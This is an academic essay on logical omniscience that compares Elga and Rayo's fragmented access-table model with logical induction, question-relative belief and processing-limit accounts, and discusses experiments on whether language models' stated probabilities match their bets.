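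This picture is simple and appealing, and Elga and Rayo call it a salient alternative to their own. But it is more lenient than Connectives. The bettor counts as competent before she has taken her one step, even though a bookmaker can already take her money.

Berto and Jago object that the theory describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that an agent who drew every conclusion within reach would fill her mind with trivialities, and that a formal theory doesn't have to specify which ones she should draw. Elga and Rayo's account is more ambitious because it treats thinking as a choice, which gives Watson a reason to analyse M instead of proving that it is either sunny or not sunny.

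Moriarty's bet also shows a gap in Skipper and Bjerring's formal model. When an agent reasons, the model replaces each impossible world with one that contains all the same sentences and perhaps some new ones, and keeps its probability the same. Reasoning can therefore raise credences but never lower them. If Watson starts with credence 1/2 in M, he can become certain that M is false, but his credence in M will still be at least 1/2. To explain why he declines the bet, Skipper and Bjerring would need another rule that discards a world once reasoning has exposed a contradiction in it.

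### Machines that choose what to compute

The idea of choosing what to think about has a long history in computer science. Elga and Rayo cite the statistician I. J. Good's 1968 paper on automatic chess, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), and later work by Nicholas Hay and colleagues. The rules of chess already settle which moves win, so a logically omniscient machine would have nothing to search for. A real program has to decide which lines of play to examine, and a line is worth examining only if it might improve the choice of move by enough to justify the time. Watson faces the same trade-off. So does a system that can prove very hard theorems, because it has to do the computation before it has the proof.

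Sometimes a machine also needs a credence in a claim that it hasn't yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a distant digit of pi. We can know what a computer is programmed to calculate and still be unsure of its output because we haven't done the calculation. The paper proposes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slow process produces proofs.

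"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner will buy or sell shares at her current price. The logical induction criterion is, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can carry out in polynomial time (that is, reasonably efficiently) should be able to make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount.

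This criterion implies a price for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" when n is large, assuming that there is no efficient way to predict the digits. Suppose the reasoner always set the price at 20 cents. A trader could sell her one share for each digit and would pay out $1 only about one time in ten. The trader would make an average of 10 cents per share, so his total profit would grow without limit. The reasoner can avoid this only if her prices settle at around 10 cents.

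Elga and Rayo's model doesn't determine what an agent's credences should be in such cases. Connectives would allow her to have credence 1/2 in each of the ten sentences about what the digit is. A competent speaker would presumably know that a digit can't have two values, but this wouldn't require her to divide her credence equally among the ten sentences. Fragmented Inference describes how she should revise her credences but doesn't specify which ones she should start with.

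Logical induction has the opposite weakness, since most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's probabilities are coherent in the limit and that she learns many logical patterns before she can verify them. But a reasoner who satisfies their criterion could still price Moriarty's sentence at 50 cents today. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical, and they note that it does not "think about what to think about", which Elga and Rayo's Watson does.

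Later work has extended the approach. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an account of rational choice for agents who repeatedly face decisions, including bets on digits of pi and games against other agents. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers claims that nobody can ever settle.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes an estimator that would work from arguments about the particular quantity being estimated, rather than relying on whichever prediction methods have done well so far, as a logical inductor does. The estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. Logical induction is still a standard reference, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it to mathematicians as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

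### Do language models need access tables?

Neither Elga and Rayo nor the researchers discussed below apply access tables to language models, but some of the experimental results look like fragmentation. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, they gave each model some of a patient's medical measurements and found the probability it assigned to diabetes, then did the same after adding the remaining measurements. They compared the new probability with the one Bayes' theorem gives from the model's own earlier estimates. The average squared difference was 0.06 for the most consistent model and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points.

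In another test, they asked the models for the probabilities of events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them the market's odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a higher probability than the market does should bet that it will happen, but no model's bets matched its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time. The mismatch wasn't generally due to an inability to bet, since every model except Gemma consistently chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss.

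Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% when asked, but bets against it when the market probability is 50%. We could describe the model with two rows, giving it a credence of 0.6 when someone asks for a probability and 0.4 when someone offers a bet. Seeing the market's odds might reasonably move its estimate towards 50%, but not normally past it. Pal and colleagues also found that the models' bets were fairly consistent with one another. When the researchers changed how the models should value money, the directions of the bets before and after the change had a correlation of around 85–90%.

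This is only weak evidence for a stable betting row, because the two betting tasks were so similar. A better test would vary the odds. If the model bets as though its credence is 0.4, it should bet on the event when the market odds imply a 30% probability and against it when they imply 50%. If its bets follow no such pattern, putting them on their own row only relabels the errors. Pal and colleagues also warn that some of the inconsistencies may come from how they measured confidence.

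More recent models seem to need a second row less. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 responses to each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

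For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Allowing two underlying numbers for each case, which is close to adding a row to an access table, did not detectably improve the predictions. When the decision was presented as a bet, weaker models often acted only at a higher probability, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

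Smolin and Wilder's method is a good way to answer Egan's worry that an access table merely redescribes behaviour. Wilder similarly argues in *do llms have beliefs* that one can rationalize any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs. An extra row is worth having only if it helps predict responses that the theorist didn't use to construct it. By this standard, the evidence favours a one-row table for the strongest models on these tasks.

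Even so, a model's recent reasoning can affect its answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked them for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An access table could represent this by treating each piece of reasoning as a separate choice condition.

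An access table could not represent a model that gives contradictory answers to the same question in the same context, because the conditions for the two answers would not differ and so could not go on separate rows. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when someone repeats a question, but models with additional training on a narrow task often do.

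All of these experiments concern uncertainty about the world, so they don't show how language models handle entailments they haven't noticed. To test that, one could offer a model bets on a theorem, vary which steps of the proof its instructions mention, and limit how much it can reason before it answers.

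## The logic student who knows the rules: objections and newer rivals

A first-year logic student learns modus ponens as a general rule that lets her infer B from A and "if A then B", for any sentences A and B. She also understands and accepts a few premises, but she misses most of the conclusions that follow from them by repeated use of the rule. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that coherent fragments cannot describe such a student, and that Elga and Rayo's model therefore fails.

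Suppose one fragment of the student's mind contains both the premises of a proof and the rule it uses. Then the premises are true, and the rule holds, at every possible world that the fragment leaves open. The first new line of the proof follows from the premises by one use of the rule, so it is also true at all of those worlds, which means that she knows it in that fragment. We can add this line to the premises and repeat the reasoning for each later line, so she already knows the conclusion in that fragment, however long the proof is.

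Bjerring and Tang point out that two premises and the ordinary rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce extremely complicated conclusions. To avoid this result, we would have to keep even a few premises and rules in separate fragments. But then we could no longer count on the student's competence. She might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot then it has many fountains. But if modus ponens is in another fragment, we have no reason to expect her to conclude that Rome has many fountains.

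One could say that the student knows the rule but doesn't recognize some steps as instances of it. Bjerring and Tang accept that this happens, usually because people haven't grasped the logical form of a long formula. But they reply that this student understands all the sentences involved, so it is unclear what else could stop her from recognizing the steps.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a 2026 article in the journal *Manuscrito*, quotes a related objection that Zeynep Soysal made in 2022. A chess player has the rules and the position in mind together, for the single task of winning. Someone proving a theorem doesn't stop knowing the axioms while she works. Soysal concludes that it is ad hoc to blame fragmentation whenever people miss a consequence of what they know.

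### What Connectives requires

Bjerring and Tang conclude that a row that respects the obvious entailments also respects every entailment that the same rules can generate. This is not true of the model as Elga and Rayo define it, because the Connectives condition requires "and" to work normally only in sentences built directly from salient ones. A row can therefore satisfy the condition without containing the general rule.

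We can check this with Bjerring and Tang's own example. Let S₁ and S₂ be two unrelated sentences. From these, the student can infer "S₁&S₂", and then "S₂&(S₁&S₂)". Suppose her starting credences come from the coin-toss measure, which gives every sentence an independent credence of 1/2. When only S₁ and S₂ are salient, Connectives makes her certain that "S₁&S₂" is true exactly when both are, so her credence in it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But "S₂&(S₁&S₂)" is built from "S₁&S₂", which isn't salient, so her credence in the longer sentence is still 1/2. The two conjunctions are logically equivalent, so a logically omniscient agent would give both 1/4.

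| Salient sentences | Credence in "S₁&S₂" | Credence in "S₂&(S₁&S₂)" | Credence in "S₁&(S₂&(S₁&S₂))" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ and S₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| These and "S₁&S₂" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| These and "S₂&(S₁&S₂)" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Bjerring and Tang suppose that the student knows S₁ and S₂. If she becomes certain of both while only those two are salient, her credence in "S₁&S₂" rises to 1, but her credence in "S₂&(S₁&S₂)" stays at 1/2. She has drawn one obvious conclusion and missed the next, yet her row is coherent. This calculation is reconstructed from Elga and Rayo's definitions, and they do not give this reply themselves.

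### Can every row leave out the general rule?

Bjerring and Tang anticipate that Elga and Rayo might appeal to particular instances of a rule. They answer that students also learn general rules, and that a good model should accommodate this knowledge.

The model cannot put the student's knowledge of the rules in a row of her table without making her practically omniscient about "not", "and" and "or" in that row. Suppose the row gives credence 0.99 to the claim that these words work normally in all sentences. Every tautology built from them is true wherever that claim holds, so the row gives each tautology a credence of at least 0.99. The student could still be ignorant in other rows.

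Elga and Rayo's account of belief suggests a reply, though they don't make it themselves. On their account, what someone believes depends on how her whole table disposes her to behave. The student can state modus ponens in an exam, apply it to short sentences and correct a classmate who misuses it. A table whose rows each contain only a few instances of the rule could predict all of this. A row with the general rules for "not", "and" and "or" would predict that in some situation she recognizes every tautology at sight. No student can do this, so the row would misdescribe her.

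Bjerring and Tang discuss a similar proposal, that knowing a rule means generally following it across one's fragments. They respond that people could also know the rule in the stronger sense, and that their argument needs only this possibility. But if belief has to show in behaviour, nobody knows the rule in the stronger sense. The reply to their argument therefore seems to succeed, though it has an awkward consequence. A row can include certainty that all the trains are late, but no row of an ordinary person's table can include certainty that all the logical words work normally, even though both look like simple general beliefs.

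### How finely can attention divide sentences?

Bjerring and Tang also doubt that salience can be as selective as the calculation requires. Once the student has inferred "S₁&S₂", she surely has it in mind, and "S₂&(S₁&S₂)" only joins it to another sentence she is already thinking about. They ask why the longer sentence wouldn't be salient too.

If "S₁&S₂" does become salient, Connectives applies to "S₂&(S₁&S₂)", as the second row of the table shows, but still not to the next sentence. The student becomes omniscient only if attending to some sentences always involves attending to everything one can build from them, and nobody can attend to that much.

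But the model puts this limit in an odd place. Connectives allows someone to be certain that it is sunny and certain that it is windy, yet have credence 1/2 in "it is windy, and it is sunny and windy", as long as she isn't separately attending to "it is sunny and windy". We would think she was confused. Elga and Rayo can say, as they do about the poker example, that a realistic account of what is obvious would be messier.

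Fragmented Inference causes more trouble because it updates every row. After following a proof line by line, the student would be certain of its result even if she lost track of the argument on the second page, just as Watson would be after checking his forty steps on separate mornings. Elga and Rayo expect a more general model to leave some rows unchanged, but updating only the rows she uses while reading the proof wouldn't solve the problem, since those are the rows on which she loses track of the argument.

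### Belief as an answer to a question

Seth Yalcin argued in 2018 that people believe things only relative to questions. *Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) develops this idea into a theory of how beliefs guide choices. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. A choice raises a question if every complete answer to the question settles how good each option would be. People act on a belief when their choice raises the question that the belief answers.

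In Hoek's main example, Juliet comes home to a note saying that someone upset has phoned. The start of the number is smudged, but she recognizes the last digits, 6300, as Romeo's and goes to see him. He isn't in, so she runs to a phone booth, dials 212-529 and realizes that she can't remember the rest. According to Hoek, at home she faced the question "Whose number ends in 6300?" and could answer it, but in the booth she faces the question "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" and can't.

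An access table could put the two situations on separate rows. Hoek objects that the table's conditions are independent of what the agent believes, so knowing what she believes gives us little idea of when she will act on it. If Mary thinks that eating beans every day will keep her healthy, and she wants to be healthy, we expect her to eat beans every day, not just when some further condition holds. Treating belief as relative to questions has an advantage here, because the agent's options and their results determine which questions she faces.

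Hoek also connects the answers to different questions. A question R is part of a question Q if every complete answer to Q settles R. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?" He proposes two rules:

- Closure under parthood: if you believe A in answer to Q, and R is part of Q, then you believe every answer to R that A entails.
- Partial closure under conjunction: if you believe A in answer to Q and B in answer to R, and R is part of Q, then you believe "A and B" in answer to Q.

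The rules allow a person to miss entailments. In an experiment that Hoek cites, one group of Arizona students estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit and another estimated the number in Michigan, which includes Detroit. The median answers were 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan. Neither question is part of the other, so the rules allow one person to give both answers. She can correct the mistake by asking how many murders there were in Detroit and in Michigan, because this larger question has both of the others as parts.

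Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2025), explains how this avoids the chain argument. Many easy inferences can add up to a hard one if each takes a little effort. But a part of a part of a question is itself a part of that question, so repeatedly moving from a question to its parts only ever reaches parts of the original question. Hoek's rules constrain how a person's answers to different questions fit together. For example, if you have beliefs about Alice's and Bob's ages and about Bob's and Carmen's ages, they must agree about Bob's age. Hoek says Yalcin imposes no such constraints.

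This is an elegant answer to the chain argument, but Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *Idle Questions*, show that parts can still be remote. Chip knows that the security code on his bank card is 107. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so "Is the code prime?" is part of that question. By closure under parthood, Chip must believe that his code is prime, that it is the 28th prime, and everything else that follows from its being 107. He could avoid this if he only had a belief about whether the code is 107, because the answer "no" would leave open whether it is prime. But he can tell a bank clerk what his code is, so he surely has a belief about "What is the code?" as well.

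Kipper and colleagues also use Juliet's case against Hoek. In the booth, she believes that the number starts with 212-529, which partly answers "What is Romeo's number?" She also believes that it ends in 6300, which answers "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?", a part of the first question. By partial closure under conjunction, she should know the whole number and be able to finish dialling. Hoek can't easily give up his rules, because he derives them from his account of how beliefs guide action. But Kipper and colleagues think his derivation of the second rule relies on a questionable assumption.

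They suggest that beliefs depend on circumstances in general, such as panic, loud music and the question at hand. They acknowledge that this resembles Elga and Rayo's view, but they want their own to cover cases without fragmentation. If they are right, question-relative belief needs something much like a choice condition.

Kipper and colleagues aim another argument at Hoek, but it also threatens Elga and Rayo's model. Chip is deciding whether to change his code to a prime number for security. He cares whether the code is prime, not whether an English sentence saying so is true. On an access table, if Chip is certain that his code is 107, it is prime at every world he considers possible. Keeping it is therefore certain to give him what he wants, so he should not pay even a penny to check. But an ordinary person who isn't sure whether 107 is prime might sensibly check, just as Watson should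 look at the note.

Moriarty's bet avoided this difficulty because it paid out on the truth of a sentence. Elga and Rayo could reply that Chip really wants a code with whatever property his bank calls "prime", and isn't sure which property that is. This may be true of someone following a bank's advice, but it is much less convincing for someone who understands the word and wants a prime.

### A machine that runs out of time

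*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* instead argues that the student misses conclusions because working them out takes time and computing power. It describes a machine with three components. Two each receive a formula, and the third applies an inference rule to the first formula, step by step. If this produces the second formula within a fixed time, the machine reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops without reporting anything.

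Suppose the machine has time to derive a second formula from a first, and a third from the second, but not the third from the first. It detects both short entailments and misses the long one. It applies the same rule every time, and we don't need to divide it into fragments to explain the result.

The author also applies this approach to Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. One of Lewis's fragments contained the beliefs that Nassau Street runs east-west and that the railway is parallel to it. These entail that the railway does not run north-south, so the fragment contains that belief too, and there should be some situation in which Lewis would act on it. But someone with Lewis's beliefs might always head north or south to follow the railway. The author suggests that such a person has not done the processing needed to combine the two beliefs. This example usefully adds to Bjerring and Tang's because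 it involves no logical words, so we can't explain it by saying that the person is unsure what those words mean.

The time limit explains the machine's mistakes well, but it is not clearly incompatible with an access table. We could give the machine a separate row for each pair of formulas it receives, with a low credence in the entailment only for the long pair. Elga and Rayo say that their tables need not match the mind's mechanisms, so they could accept that the rows differ because of the time limit. The author denies that the two short entailments can be on separate rows, since a competent agent should have access to both in one situation. This is plausible for two short steps but much less plausible for forty.

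The author admits that the approach still lacks a general principle linking access to belief, and that psychologists would have to discover how people process information. The approach also lacks a theory of choice. If Watson were such a machine, we would know why he hadn't solved the problem, but we would still need his credences and utilities to say whether he should look at the note.

### Two or three facts, but not seven or eight

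Wolfgang Schwarz, who criticized impossible worlds in earlier work with Bjerring, argues in a 2026 blog post, *Logical omniscience*, that neither impossible worlds nor fragments are enough. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, only a + b matters. She already knew each fact he used, and he only helped her put them together.

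Schwarz thinks fragmentation is more promising than impossible worlds, but too crude. People can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but they fail to combine seven or eight. He says no fragmentation model he knows of accounts for this.

An access table can represent a limit on how many facts someone can attend to at once, although Elga and Rayo don't discuss the case. Suppose someone can attend to any three of eight facts at once. Her table could have a row for each of the 56 possible sets of three, and no row with all eight. The table wouldn't explain why her limit is three. Fragmented Inference would also remove the limit if the eight were logical facts, because once she had considered a few of these sets, every row would contain all eight.

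In a harder case, Schwarz imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. If we describe his mistake with impossible worlds, he must have given some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. Schwarz asks what that situation would be like. Perhaps in it the opponent's bishop couldn't reach the crucial square, but he knew that it could. He argues that he failed to access information he already had.

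We can ask the same question about an access table. If the move maximized expected utility on his row, he must have had some credence, on that row, in worlds where the move was safe, perhaps because bishops move differently there. That sounds like ignorance of the rules. Elga and Rayo could answer that the row describes only the information guiding his move, and that other rows show what he knows. For example, he has high credence in the right answer on the row for being asked where the bishop in front of him can go.
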